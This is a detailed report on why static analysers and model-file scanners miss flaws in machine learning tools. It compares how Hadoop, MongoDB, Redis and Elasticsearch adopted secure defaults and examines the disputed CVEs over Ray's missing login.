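Whoever sends the request chooses the file and its format. If that person can also upload files to the server, they can make it load a pickle that contains their own code. A programmer can follow the path from the request to `pickle.load` in a minute, but a taint analyser could lose it in three places:

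- The line that starts with `@` is a decorator, which here registers `load_model` to handle requests. No other line calls the function, so the analyser needs a rule for this particular web library before it will treat `request` as a source.
- `load` is a value that the program takes from a dictionary while running. The analyser has to work out which functions it could be, a problem known as dynamic dispatch.
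- `open` turns a path into a file, so the analyser needs a rule that a tainted path produces a tainted file.

Some programs make this harder by reading a loader's name from a configuration file and importing the loader at run time, so the name may not appear anywhere in the source code.

### Libraries without rules

GitHub's CodeQL, one of the best-known taint analysers, can overlook a flaw if its rules lack a source, a sink or a step between them, according to the company's *CodeQL team uses AI to power vulnerability detection in code* (2023). The CodeQL team used to write these rules by hand, which took a long time because there are thousands of open-source frameworks. It chose which Python libraries to support by popularity and user feedback, and most of the additions in GitHub's *CodeQL code scanning now recognizes more Python libraries and frameworks* (2021) were for websites and databases.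 The three Python frameworks that Semgrep lists as ones its engine can analyse in depth, Django, Flask and FastAPI, are all for the web.

The best evidence that missing rules matter comes from Gradio, a Hugging Face library for building web pages around machine learning models. GitHub's *CodeQL zero to hero part 4* describes a researcher who added rules for Gradio to CodeQL and then found 11 vulnerabilities in open-source projects, including stable-diffusion-webui, an image-generation tool that is among the most popular projects on GitHub. The code was already public, and anyone could have scanned it. But the findings also show that taint analysis works on machine learning code once somebody writes the rules, and GitHub's *CodeQL documentation* now lists Gradio as a supported library.

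Default settings can also hide a path. In 2023 CodeQL by default treated only data from remote sources, such as web requests, as tainted. That year GitHub introduced an option for Java programs that adds local files, command-line arguments and environment variables (*Code scanning is now more adaptable to your codebase*, 2023). The default is sensible for a website but suits a training tool less well, because the user often gives the model's file path on the command line and the danger is inside the local file.

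### Calls that the analyser misses

To follow data from one function to another, an analyser needs a call graph, a map of which functions call which. Tools that draw these maps do very well on small test programs, but real projects are much harder. *CPyGraph* (2026) reports that its own tool and an older one, PyCG, each found all the calls in 103 of 112 small test programs. *When Static Reachability Says No* (Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski, 2026) cites an earlier comparison on 39 projects in which PyCG's maps contained only 49% of the calls that occurred when the programs ran.

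They also tested another tool, Joern, on asciinema, a program that records terminal sessions. The call graph they built with Joern showed 123 of asciinema's 134 functions as unreachable, but 113 of those 123 executed when they ran the program. Restoring four missing calls made 50 of these functions reachable, because a function appears unreachable if the graph lacks any call needed to reach it. The graph also marked five security warnings as unreachable, although every function containing them ran. A team that used the graph to filter out irrelevant warnings would have discarded all five.

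These rates are probably worse than usual, because Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski chose programs on which Joern disagreed with a map drawn by hand. Also, asciinema isn't a machine learning tool. But many of the missing calls involved functions, classes or objects that the program passed around as values, as the invented program does with its loaders.

The same difficulty appears in another form in a real machine learning tool. Dong, Chen and colleagues began *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (2026) with a known flaw in LLaMA-Factory, a popular program for adapting language models. LLaMA-Factory let users supply the path of an adapter, a small file of extra weights, and passed that path directly to PyTorch's loading function without a safety check. Dong and colleagues found the same flaw in a similar tool, ms-swift, but there the web page put the path into an operating system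 command, which started a second program that loaded the file. Because no function in the first program called the loader, an analyser that relied on a call graph could miss the connection.

Analysers can also lose track of data where Python calls native code. An analyser for Python can't read a compiled C++ or CUDA routine, and a separate analyser for C++ doesn't show what the Python code is supposed to pass in. Gu and colleagues' tool falls back on approximate descriptions of native code. *POLYFLOW* (2026) tracks data between Python and C, but it needs prior information about the functions that connect them. According to *Rise From The Ashes* (2026), many bugs in frameworks such as PyTorch lie between the language layers, and developers still lack a practical static method for finding those caused by inconsistent handling of tensors. That study covers bugs in general, so it doesn't show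 how many an attacker could exploit.

### Results on known flaws

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools for Python*, tested eight scanners on real vulnerabilities. No scanner found more than about 40% of them, and all eight together found 66.7%. Gu and colleagues used the same collection, 108 CVEs from 62 popular projects, to compare the scanners with their own tool, PyFlow. They also used 120 programs that a language model had written to contain one flaw each. These are some of their results:

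| Scanner | Flaws found in generated programs | Real CVEs found | Precision on real programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyFlow | 85.8% | 48.1% | 71.2% |
| Semgrep | 65.8% | 40.7% | 65.7% |
| CodeQL | 40.8% | 31.8% | 72.3% |
| Bandit | 40.0% | 27.8% | 60.0% |
| Snyk | 70.5% | 11.9% | 80.0% |

Precision is the share of a scanner's reports that were correct, and a report on a repaired version of a program counted as wrong. Gu and colleagues ran the other scanners with default settings, so a team that tuned them might do better. PyFlow hit the ten-minute time limit on 45 of the 206 program versions.

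These results show that a clean scan does not prove software is safe, but they also weaken the claim that machine learning is a special case. The scanners missed most of the flaws in the collection, which covers web frameworks, command-line tools and other ordinary Python software.

Dong and colleagues ran a more relevant test, searching 20 AI projects, including LLaMA-Factory and NVIDIA's NeMo, for variants of eight known vulnerabilities. A combination of CodeQL and a language model found 10 of the 69 flaws that they judged to be real (14.5%) and raised 16 false alarms. Their own AI system found 24 and raised seven false alarms. The two studies chose their flaws in different ways, so the gap between this 14.5% and CodeQL's 31.8% in the other study doesn't show that machine learning code is twice as hard to find flaws in.

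### Notebooks

A notebook is awkward to scan because it stores code, text and results together in JSON, and a scanner that opens only Python files will skip it. The extracted code may also include notebook commands that Python's parser rejects. Users can run the pieces of code in any order, so the order in the file may not be the one that produced the results. Human reviewers can also miss a one-line code change when a chart changes, because a tool that compares files line by line may show thousands of characters of encoded image.

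Developers have built analysers specifically for notebooks, such as the one in *Pynblint* (2022). It's less clear that the gap has led to many serious flaws. *On Code Reuse from StackOverflow* (2023) reports 7,039 warnings from running Bandit on notebook code. Importing pickle was among the ten most common reasons, but 73% of the warnings were of low severity and fewer than 1% were of high severity. *Exploring the Jupyter Ecosystem* (2025) found no security issues in the notebook documents it examined. It did find vulnerabilities in the software that runs notebooks, but most of the serious ones in its 60 CVE reports concerned web security or access control, which conventional tools look for. Unscanned notebook code probably matters most when someone later copies it into a server.

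### Model files and their scanners

A source code scanner normally ignores model files because it treats them as data. Inspecting them is left to model scanners, which disassemble a pickle file into instructions and check the functions it references. ModelScan mostly uses a blocklist of dangerous functions, Fickling uses an allowlist of safe ones, and PickleScan combines the two.

A blocklist misses dangerous functions that nobody thought to add, while an allowlist flags harmless functions that nobody has approved. Some functions don't clearly belong on either list. For example, Python's `getattr`, which fetches part of an object by name, can help an attacker, but the loading process for YOLO image-recognition models also uses it to rebuild the model.

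Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, tested four scanners on the 84 malicious and 252 harmless models that Kellas and colleagues had collected for PickleBall. They also tested the scanners on 41 malicious models that they had found on Hugging Face themselves.

| Scanner | Missed, of 84 malicious | Flagged, of 252 harmless | Detected, of the 41 found online |
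|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 9 | 16 | 29% |
| PickleScan | 5 | 16 | 56% |
| ModelAudit | 2 | 91 | 93% |
| Fickling | 82 | 252 | 80% |

The last column is a better guide to performance on new uploads, although the 41 models include only those that Ali and Case's own method could detect. Researchers have also evaded these scanners deliberately. None of the four detected all 29 published variants that Ali and Case tried.

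Qin and colleagues tested the tools on a larger collection that included the same 336 models, and some of their results differ greatly from Ali and Case's. PickleScan caught every malicious model it could read but flagged 28.7% of the harmless ones, compared with 6.3% in Ali and Case's test. The newer models in the collection explain only part of the increase, so the two teams probably also counted PickleScan's warnings differently. The results for Fickling differ even more. It missed almost every malicious model in Ali and Case's test, where they report that it couldn't read PyTorch's archives. Qin and colleagues got it to read nearly everything, and it missed only 1.2% of the malicious models. Both teams found that it flagged practically all harmless models. ModelScan raised few false alarms in either test, but it couldn't read about a fifth of Qin and colleagues' files.

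False alarms matter a great deal because malicious models are rare. Ali and Case found 41 among 105,000 recent uploads to Hugging Face. At that rate, a scanner that wrongly flagged 6% of harmless models would raise about 150 false alarms for each malicious model, even if it caught every malicious one.

Hugging Face's own labels can also be false alarms. Of 8,859 files with scan results in Qin and colleagues' sample of popular repositories, about a third were labeled "caution". Another 21 were labeled "unsafe", but Qin and colleagues inspected them and found nothing malicious. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) explains that Hugging Face shows the most severe label from any of its scanners. This helps when only one scanner detects an attack, but an error by one scanner can also make a harmless model look dangerous. A user who has seen several such labels on well-known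 models may start to ignore them.

Newer scanners try to detect what a file does with a function. Ali and Case's tool, ModelShield, runs the model in a monitored process and looks for harmful behaviour, such as reading a password file and then sending data over the network. It raised no false alarms on the 252 harmless models but missed 37 of the 84 malicious ones. Most of the missed models did nothing harmful when they ran, including 16 that only printed text. One of the models it found online gave an attacker remote control of the user's machine. That model had been on Hugging Face for three days and had been downloaded 108 times.

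Qin and colleagues' scanner, DITTO, traces how a file would use each suspicious function and asks a language model whether that use looks like normal loading. It caught all 92 malicious models in their collection and flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. But with a different language model, it missed 24 of the 92, mostly simple demonstrations of an attack. DITTO's accuracy therefore depends on the language model, which the user may not be able to evaluate.

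### Warnings that developers already had

Simple tools have long warned about the most familiar dangers. Bandit flags `eval` and `pickle.load`, and its *B614* check flags unsafe use of PyTorch's loading function and recommends safetensors. Semgrep has general rules against pickle and several similar libraries. In the invented program, Bandit would flag `pickle.load` on the third line without tracking data flow, so the obstacles that defeat taint analysis wouldn't affect it.

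Trail of Bits' *Secure your machine learning with Semgrep* (2022) includes a more specific rule for functions in PyTorch's distributed package that use pickle internally. Developers might not guess this from the functions' names. A rule against pickle would probably also have flagged the unsafe deserialization in vLLM's message-passing flaw, but not the open port.

The flaws are mostly familiar. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) examined 295 security advisories that refer to language-model packages. Code injection was the most common type of flaw, followed by command injection and unsafe deserialization, and the paper found no new type specific to language models. Scanner developers therefore need to write rules for more libraries, but they can keep their existing categories of flaws.

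It is hard to say how many developers dismissed these warnings, and doing so isn't always careless. Bandit gives the same warning whether a researcher is loading a file they saved yesterday or a company is loading one from a stranger. Developers who have learned that most of these warnings don't matter in their own work may overlook one that does. Taint analysis is supposed to distinguish trusted files from untrusted ones, so its failures on machine learning code still matter.

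Ordinary security tools can report a dangerous line of code, but they usually can't determine whether a missing login is a flaw. That depends on who can reach the server, which is usually recorded in the operator's network settings. For example, a taint analyser could correctly report that Ray runs code from incoming requests, and Ray's maintainers could rightly answer that this is its purpose.

Dong and colleagues' system mistakenly flagged a notebook feature in NVIDIA's IsaacSim because the feature ran code supplied by the user, although the user already had permission to run code there. They concluded that the system needed to account better for security policy to tell intended features from vulnerabilities.

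People can supply some of that understanding. Trail of Bits' *Auditing Gradio 5, Hugging Face's ML GUI framework* (2024) reports eight high-severity issues that human reviewers found before the release. Gradio's developers said many of the findings required deep knowledge of how people use Gradio. Finding an open port takes less expertise, since an operator can try to connect from another machine.

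## The view that every young software ecosystem goes through this

According to the sixth explanation, most new software starts out trusting its users, spreads to settings its developers didn't plan for, comes under attack and then adds protection. Attackers were finding open ports on databases before many of today's machine learning tools existed. If this pattern holds, machine learning tools are at an early stage, and comparing them with a mature web framework such as Django is unfair.

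The best evidence comes from an earlier wave of software for storing and processing large amounts of data. Hadoop, MongoDB, Redis and Elasticsearch all became very popular, and none originally required a login.

### Hadoop and the shared cluster

Hadoop spreads large datasets over many machines and runs users' programs on them, so it resembles Ray and Dask more closely than the other three do. Its early versions were designed for clusters where everyone was a trusted colleague. When someone connected, Hadoop accepted whatever username that person's computer sent. Files had owners and permissions, but anyone could claim to be the owner. *Hadoop Security Design* (O'Malley, Zhang and colleagues, 2009) lists other gaps. The machines that held the data did not check permissions, and a user's program could register itself as one of the cluster's own workers. The security consultant Becherer (2010)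 pointed out in *Hadoop Security Design?* that people who shared a cluster therefore had to trust each other completely.

*Hadoop Security* (O'Malley, 2010) reports that this suited small teams, but large corporations needed more control. Yahoo, Hadoop's largest user and contributor, had 38,000 computers in about 20 clusters by 2010, and hundreds of employees used them each month. Yahoo had to keep financial and personal data on separate clusters because users could so easily impersonate one another. *Integrating Kerberos into Apache Hadoop* (O'Malley, 2010) describes how eight developers solved this in roughly six months by connecting Hadoop to Kerberos, an established system in which a central server issues tickets that prove a user's identity.

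Hadoop's security design addresses lost speed and the difficulty of delivering secrets to many machines, two objections that maintainers of machine learning tools still raise. Yahoo's team required that security slow a standard test workload by no more than 3%. A job could start thousands of tasks at once, and the Kerberos server might be overloaded if each task requested a ticket, so the user proves their identity once and receives a token that Hadoop passes to all the job's tasks. The team left out encryption and assumed that data would travel only over trusted networks, a compromise that operators of a training cluster could also make.

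The login was optional because some clusters had only one user, and it is still optional and off by default. *Hadoop in Secure Mode*, from the Apache Hadoop 3.3.6 manual, tells operators of a cluster with default settings to keep attackers out by restricting all network access.

### MongoDB and the ransom notes

MongoDB is a database that stores records without requiring them to fit fixed tables. It used to accept connections on all of a machine's network interfaces without asking for a password. Outsiders noticed the danger early. In March 2011, *make mongod bind to localhost by default* (McCallum, 2011) changed the Fedora Linux package so that only programs on the same machine could connect. In February 2012, Shtylman reported that MongoDB's own Debian Linux package lacked this setting, which left users vulnerable if they didn't know about it.

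MongoDB's developers took a little over two years to change the default, according to *It's the Data, Stupid!*, a July 2015 post by the founder of Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. The change, in version 2.6, covered only the official packages for two families of Linux. People who installed MongoDB in other ways still got an open server, as did people who installed a maintenance release of version 2.4 as late as April 2015.

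That July, Shodan found nearly 30,000 MongoDB servers on the internet without access control. By December there were at least 35,000, and the most common version was 3.0.7, a recent release. Shodan's *It's Still the Data, Stupid!* suggests that many people were changing the safer setting, or keeping their old configuration files when they upgraded.

At the end of 2016, attackers began connecting to these servers, deleting the data and leaving notes that demanded payment for its return. They hit more than 33,000 databases within weeks, according to SecurityWeek's *MongoDB Tightens Security Amid New Database Attacks*, and by mid-January they had moved on to Hadoop and another database, CouchDB. *Hands Off my Database* (2019) identified 160 ransom payments by MongoDB victims, totaling 26.35 bitcoins. In many cases paying probably didn't help, because the typical attacker had simply deleted the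 data.

After another wave of attacks in September 2017, MongoDB made the server listen only on localhost by default, however people installed it. Ottenheimer's *New MongoDB 3.6 Security Features* announced the change in December 2017, nearly six years after Shtylman's report and about 11 months after the worst attacks. The change did not make passwords compulsory. MongoDB's chief technology officer said that if users turned on networking without authentication, "we can't help you at that point".

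The number of unprotected servers has since fallen sharply. According to SecurityWeek's *Over 1,400 MongoDB Databases Ransacked by Threat Actor*, the security company Flare found more than 200,000 MongoDB servers visible on the internet in January 2026, but only 3,100 were unprotected. That is less than a tenth of Shodan's count for December 2015. The two companies may have counted differently, and other changes, such as the growth of hosted databases, could account for some of the fall.

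Some of the remaining exposure comes from mistakes that MongoDB's default can't prevent. *Yes, the network is hostile, even yours* describes how NewsBlur, a news-reading service, moved its database into a container and accidentally opened the port to the internet, apparently because of Docker's default settings. An attacker held about 250 GB of data for ransom. The hospital analyst in the Dask example could make the same mistake.

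A password doesn't always protect an exposed server either. In December 2025 Shadowserver's *Open MongoDB Report* warned that attackers were exploiting a flaw that leaked parts of a server's memory to people who had not logged in. This is a reason to use network isolation even for software that has a login.

### Redis and its author's own attack

Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the in-memory data store Redis and writes as antirez, took much the same position as the maintainers of llama.cpp's RPC server. He said Redis was "totally insecure" if strangers could reach it, so operators had to protect it themselves. In *Redis Security*, the slides for a later talk, he wrote, "If you can't firewall port 6379 maybe it's not my fault."

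In November 2015 antirez showed what this meant in a blog post, taking over a laptop through an unprotected copy of Redis in a few seconds. Attackers soon used the method on other people's servers, and antirez changed the published steps so they wouldn't work if copied. The next month *3 Critical Points about Security* (Haber, 2015), a post on the Redis company's blog, linked a rise in reported Redis breaches to the demonstration.

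Until then, antirez had refused to make Redis listen only on localhost when someone started it without a configuration file. He thought the restriction would annoy developers who were just trying the software and might not protect careless users, who would delete the setting as soon as another machine couldn't connect. Shodan's December figures for MongoDB suggest this fear was reasonable.

The eventual solution, protected mode, took account of both problems. If the operator has set neither a password nor a network address, Redis refuses commands from other machines but replies with an error message that explains the danger and lists four ways to allow access. An operator who runs into the restriction therefore learns why it exists without having to read the manual. Protected mode arrived in version 3.2, which the hosting company Heroku (2016) made its default on 27 May 2016, less than seven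 months after the blog post.

A few months later, antirez looked up Redis on Shodan and found 8,786 servers. Of these, 2,429 ran version 3.2, and only three of those were open to strangers. The other 2,426 returned the protected-mode error, so their operators had left them reachable from the internet without a password, and the new default kept strangers out. This is unusually direct evidence that a default can work, because the result can't be explained by early upgraders being more careful.

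Redis later added encryption and separate permissions for different users. antirez explained that Redis was now used everywhere, including in places where such features were "a must". The current manual still describes Redis as software for trusted clients in trusted environments.

### Elasticsearch and the paid login

Elasticsearch searches large collections of text and records, often across several machines. Elastic, the company behind it, offered login and encryption only with a paid subscription, so users of the free version had to rely on their networks for protection or find security software elsewhere.

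Elasticsearch was another target in January 2017. Rapid7's *The Ransomware Chronicles* (2017) attributes the attacks mainly to default settings that left most such servers open to any address without authentication. Leaks continued for years, and one in 2019 exposed data on 1.2 billion people. *Data security as a top priority in the digital world* (2022) calls it one of the largest leaks from a single source in history.

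Elastic also had a competitor in Amazon's cloud division, AWS, which on 11 March 2019 released its own free distribution of Elasticsearch with a security add-on. Ten weeks later, Elastic made encryption, user accounts and role-based permissions free. The timing suggests that Amazon's release influenced this decision. But The Hacker News' *Core Elastic Stack Security Features Now Available For Free Users As Well* (2019) reports that thousands of insecure servers had exposed personal data in the preceding months, so Elastic had more than one reason to act.

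Free security features still didn't protect people who never turned them on. Elastic's *Getting started with security enabled by default in three easy steps* (2021) describes how this happened. Someone builds a trial system on a local network with sample data and doesn't bother to secure it. The trial goes well, the company invests in it, and it becomes a production system without anyone revisiting security, much as research tools become infrastructure.

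Elastic spent a year making the set-up simpler, then turned security on by default in version 8.0, in early 2022. The first time a new cluster starts, the software automatically creates certificates, encryption keys, an administrator password and a token that lets other programs join. Each installation gets different secrets. Elastic argues that common default passwords create a false sense of security. Amazon's add-on had come with such passwords, which AWS told users to change. Clusters upgraded from an older version kept their existing settings.

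### What prompted the changes

| Software | Warning or harm | Safer setting | Time to secure default | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadoop | Yahoo's team lists the risks, October 2009 | Optional login, 2010 | Still off by default in version 3.3.6 | Unknown |
| MongoDB | Bug report, February 2012; ransom wave, winter 2016–17 | Localhost only: some packages from 2.6, all from 3.6 (December 2017) | Nearly 6 years from the report, 11 months from the wave | Open servers: 35,000 in 2015, 3,100 in 2026 (counts may differ in method) |
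| Redis | Author's attack and real break-ins, November 2015 | Protected mode, by May 2016 | Under 7 months | 3 of 2,429 visible servers with the new version were open |
| Elasticsearch | Ransom attacks, January 2017 | Free login, May 2019; on by default, early 2022 | About 5 years | Unknown |

Mass exploitation came before three of the four changes, but it wasn't the only cause. Redis changed quickly, probably because its author had the authority to decide and the fix was small. Elastic had to give up something it sold and automate the creation of certificates. For Hadoop, the pressure came from one very large user that could also pay developers to do the work. Regulation plays no part in any of these accounts.

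The histories fit the economic argument about shipping early. Maintainers act when insecurity begins to lose them something, such as an important user, a good reputation or an advantage over a competitor. MongoDB's developers had known about their insecure default for years. A bug report was enough to get the packages changed, but the developers changed the server itself only after the attacks.

The effects are harder to judge than the dates. *NoSQL security* (2022) found that, among several kinds of exposed database, those requiring a login by default mostly did better than those that left it off or lacked one. CouchDB, which attackers had hit in 2017, was among the better ones. But PostgreSQL, a traditional database with fairly safe defaults, had the second-worst result, after MongoDB, so the default isn't the only factor.

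### How far machine learning is different

One objection to the comparison is that the developers of machine learning tools could have learned from these cases. vLLM and llama.cpp's RPC server both appeared after Elasticsearch had turned on security by default. Some of the parallels are close. Malicious web pages could make a visitor's browser send commands to a copy of Redis on the same machine, so Redis's developers made it close the connection whenever a message looked like a web request. Ray's developers faced the same kind of attack years later.

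However, the database developers had also ignored lessons that were already public. Shodan pointed out in 2015 that when MongoDB was leaving its ports open, MySQL and PostgreSQL already listened only on the local machine and had some form of access control by default. An internet standards document had warned in 2002 that programs end up on the internet even if their designers never intended it. If anything, machine learning developers' failure to learn from older software makes their field more like its predecessors.

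Costly hardware is a more real difference, though it could either speed up or delay security improvements. A GPU cluster is worth stealing time on even if it holds no interesting data, so attackers have a reason to look for one soon after a tool becomes popular. That ought to shorten the time a tool can go without a login before it is attacked. But someone using stolen processors wants to stay unnoticed, whereas the MongoDB attackers left notes, so maintainers may hear less about the harm and feel less pressure to change. Hadoop also weakens the contrast, since a company with 38,000 servers has expensive hardware too.

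The need to run users' code matters most. A database that listens only on localhost is still useful to a developer building a website on one machine, but a cluster tool eventually has to accept work from other machines. For a cluster tool, MongoDB's solution and Redis's protected mode therefore only postpone the problem. Hadoop, the nearest equivalent to Ray or Dask, is the only one of the four projects that never made its protection the default.

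Elasticsearch is evidence that cluster software can have secure defaults. It runs across several machines and creates the necessary certificates and tokens itself. Unlike some cluster software, it isn't designed to run arbitrary programs, but that difference affects what users can do after logging in and doesn't prevent the software from checking who they are. Dask's cloud add-on already creates keys in a similar way on some services. The obstacle is the work of automating the set-up, which took Elastic's paid staff a year.

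The four histories also involve open ports, so they offer little evidence about files that carry code. That problem isn't unique to machine learning either, since Java and Ruby have had similar flaws. But changing a port's default affects only how people connect to a program, whereas changing a file format can make years of saved models unreadable. A safer default for loading models may therefore take longer to adopt than the databases' safer defaults did.

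### Whether maturity explains anything

Much old software is insecure, which is evidence against the view that software outgrows insecurity with age. *An Analysis of Protocol Design* (Fiebig, Lichtblau and colleagues, 2016) surveys decades of internet protocols, the rules by which programs exchange messages. Telnet, a way of controlling a computer remotely, dates from 1969, and SSH, a secure replacement, has existed since 1995. Yet more than 10 million devices had an open Telnet port when the paper was written, because manufacturers of home routers and other connected devices had adopted Telnet as a simple default. Memcached, a program similar to Redis, gained strong authentication in 2009, but only two of the seven operating systems that Fiebig and colleagues checked included it in their standard version, and only since 2014.

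One account of this history describes a cycle rather than the steady progress that the maturity view predicts. The designers of the early internet assumed that everyone on it was friendly. When that stopped being true, they put their protocols behind firewalls. Firewalls failed too often, so the next generation of protocols had thorough security built in. Many of these were so complicated that operators avoided them. Developers of cloud software and the newer databases then returned to simple programs that trusted everyone inside a protected network. Amazon's engineers, for example, wrote that the environment of their database Dynamo was "assumed to be non-hostile". In this account, developers who are new to networked software often repeat earlier mistakes, regardless of the field's age.

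Most machine learning tools fit the last stage of this cycle well. This supports the maturity view's claim that they are not unusual, but not its reassuring claim that the problem will go away by itself, because one project can improve while developers elsewhere start again from the same assumption.

Older machine learning tools aren't consistently more secure than newer ones either. TensorFlow is older than vLLM, but TensorFlow's server still has no login. Pickle is the clearest counterexample, since its default loader is still unsafe more than two decades after the first warnings.

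"Maturity" is mostly a name for several things that tend to happen as software becomes popular. Companies with sensitive data adopt it, attackers notice it, competitors appear, and somebody starts paying for its development. Each of these can lead to a safer default, but none happens at a particular age, and maintainers can respond in different ways. Yahoo paid for a login and left it optional, while Elastic first charged for one and later required it. To predict when a machine learning tool will change, it is much more useful to know who is losing money from its present default, and whether they can influence the maintainers, than to know the tool's age.

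The comparison does help in judging blame. An operator who left MongoDB open in 2015 made the same mistake as tens of thousands of others, with software whose safer default was incomplete. An error that common is hard to attribute to individual carelessness. Redis's protected mode strengthens this point, because operators of 2,426 servers had made the error and a single change by the maintainer prevented the harm.

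## Who is responsible when a documented behaviour is dangerous

Maintainers who have warned users about a danger often feel they have done their part. Researchers who expect people to get hurt anyway may want the behaviour recorded as a vulnerability. The two sides usually argue over whether it should have a CVE, because a CVE triggers alerts in other people's scanners and puts pressure on the maintainer to change something.

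### How CVE assignment works

Nearly 500 organisations can add entries to the CVE catalogue. These CVE numbering authorities (CNAs) include software companies, open-source projects, security researchers and government agencies. Each covers a defined scope, such as its own products. MITRE, the US non-profit that maintains the catalogue, also acts as a CNA of last resort for software that no other CNA covers. Bodies called Roots supervise the CNAs.

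The current procedure comes from the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which took effect on 25 August 2026:

1. A researcher contacts the CNA whose scope fits best. This is often the maintainer's own organisation, which therefore gets the first chance to decide.
2. The CNA judges whether the behaviour is a vulnerability. If it is, and the CNA expects it to become public, the CNA assigns an identifier.
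3. If the flaw is already public and the CNA refuses or stays silent for 72 hours, a Root decides. A Root that finds a vulnerability must get another CNA to assign an identifier within 72 hours of learning about the refusal.
4. If the flaw isn't public and the CNA sees no vulnerability, the researcher has to open a dispute.
5. The CNA publishes a record that describes the flaw, names at least one product and links to at least one public source.

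Maintainers who are not CNAs have less influence. CNAs should try to notify them, but a CNA of last resort may skip this if it lacks resources. A maintainer could therefore first hear of an entry from a user whose scanner flagged it.

Responsibility depends largely on what counts as a vulnerability. The definition includes behaviour that lets someone violate "an explicit or implicit security policy", and both sides can appeal to that phrase. Ray's explicit policy is that anyone who can reach a cluster may run code on it, so a stranger who does this doesn't violate that policy. But most operators have an implicit policy that strangers may not use their machines.

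The rules on default settings are similarly open to interpretation. CNAs should generally treat an insecure default as a vulnerability, particularly if it would surprise users or an attacker could exploit it directly, but they may make an exception for defaults that are consistently well documented and widely known. A missing login that the maintainers describe on their security page arguably fits both the rule and the exception. The CVE Program expects more disputes over defaults than over other decisions, and a CNA that can't decide should assign an identifier.

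### What a dispute can achieve

Anyone can dispute a CVE entry. Under the CVE Program's original policy (2022), the objector sends reasons and evidence to the CNA, which has three business days to acknowledge them and normally five more to decide. Either side can then appeal to the Root above that CNA, then to a Top-Level Root, and finally to the Council of Roots, which may decline the case and whose decision is final. The programme revised the policy in July 2025 after people complained that the process was like a "black box", according to the CVE Program's *CVE Announce* (2025).

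A CNA can correct the record, reject it, which withdraws the entry, or keep it and add a "disputed" tag with an explanation. VulDB, a vulnerability database that is also a CNA, publishes the objector's reasons with the entry and withdraws the entry only if it is entirely wrong. We Speak CVE's *CVE Records States and Tags* explains that the tag can be temporary or permanent. A disputed CVE therefore doesn't mean anyone has ruled for the maintainer.

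Few CVE entries are disputed. runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026) counted 120 disputed entries among the 40,480 with a 2025 identifier, or about 0.3%. CNAs had rejected only 18 others after a dispute. For 2024, the figures were 105 disputed and 82 rejected, so the chance that a disputed entry avoids rejection differed considerably between the two years.

In October 2025 the programme's board discussed entries that stay disputed forever. One suggestion was to have a group with several perspectives make a final decision. Others preferred to keep publishing both views and let readers decide what applied to their own systems (CVE Board minutes, 2025). That is a lot to expect of readers, many of whom see only a line in a scanner's report.

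### The Ray case

An early version of Ray's security page told operators to use a secure network without public-facing ports. It listed unauthorised access to Redis, which Ray then used internally, as the most common threat, and an attacker could exploit Redis to run code. In the broader current documentation, Ray's maintainers write that security and isolation "must be enforced outside of the Ray Cluster", and they make the providers of computing platforms responsible for a sufficiently controlled network.

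In August 2023, researchers at the security company Bishop Fox reported several flaws to Anyscale, the company behind Ray. One let anyone who could reach Ray's job submission service run code through it without logging in. Another security company, Protect AI, had already reported two of the same flaws privately, according to Dark Reading's *Critical Vulns Found in Ray Open Source Framework for AI/ML Workloads*. Bishop Fox published its findings that November, and MITRE assigned the missing login requirement the identifier CVE-2023-48022.

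MITRE's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) is tagged as disputed. It records Anyscale's position that the report is "irrelevant" because Ray "is not intended for use outside of a strictly controlled network environment".

Anyscale responded two days after MITRE published the record. In *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023), the company said it had fixed four of five reported problems, which it called bugs rather than vulnerabilities. The fifth was the missing login. According to a summary of the post by Plushcap, a site that tracks company blogs, Anyscale considered this a design decision because Ray's security boundary lay outside the cluster, but it recognised that a login would be a useful extra layer of defence and planned to add one.

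A maintainer that disputes a vulnerability may still act on it. OSV's *CVE-2023-48023* (2023) describes a companion flaw that let an attacker make a Ray server send requests to other systems. Anyscale disputes that entry on the same ground, but according to an update from Bishop Fox (2023), it said that Ray 2.8.1 fixed the problem.

Wiz's *CVE-2023-48022* dates the first exploitation of the behaviour to September 2023, before the CVE entry existed. In March 2024 the security company Oligo described a campaign it called ShadowRay, in which attackers used exposed clusters to mine cryptocurrency and stole passwords and keys from them. Oligo reported a second campaign in November 2025, in which attackers also used captured clusters to find and attack others.

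Ray's developers revised the security documentation on 26 March 2024 to be "more precise" about the dashboard, the job service and the client program, according to the change log in Ray's *SECURITY.md* (2022). This suggests that the earlier warning was less clear about the parts of Ray that attackers were using.

### The login and the second CVE

Ray 2.52.0 added the optional token in November 2025, two years after Anyscale said it planned a login. Saglam called authentication "a missing layer" in Ray's security when announcing the change. Anyscale's hosted service already had comparable protection, so paying customers had a login before users of the free version did, as with Elasticsearch.

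The announcement also wrongly said that the token would ship as "opt-out", or enabled by default, which could have misled operators. They had to turn it on themselves. Ray's *Token Authentication*, a design document for developers, still listed "disabled" as the default in May 2026. In August, *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* (Saglam, 2026) described the token as "currently opt-in".

VulnCheck, a CNA, published an entry for the insecure default, CVE-2025-34351, on 27 November 2025. Five days later, VulnCheck rejected the entry at MITRE's request because it "did not identify a valid vulnerability based on the vendor's product security model", as recorded in OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025). A week later, VulnCheck added that the entry conflicted with CVE-2023-48022.

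The two outcomes are hard to reconcile. The newer entry was withdrawn because of Anyscale's security model, but the older one is still in the catalogue despite the same objection. Avoiding a duplicate would have been reason enough to withdraw the newer entry. The August 2026 rules offer little help because they don't apply to existing entries. Under them, CNAs should accept a maintainer's judgment when it changes a default to address a vulnerability, but Anyscale is changing this default while denying that it was a vulnerability.

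In version 2.59, the login is on by default only for local clusters, so an operator who spreads a cluster over several machines still has to turn it on and copy the token to each machine. According to Ray's development documentation from November 2026, version 2.61 will extend the login to every cluster. The main command for starting a cluster will fail if there is no token, and a machine without the right token won't be able to join. Ray's launcher for rented machines will create the token and copy it to them.

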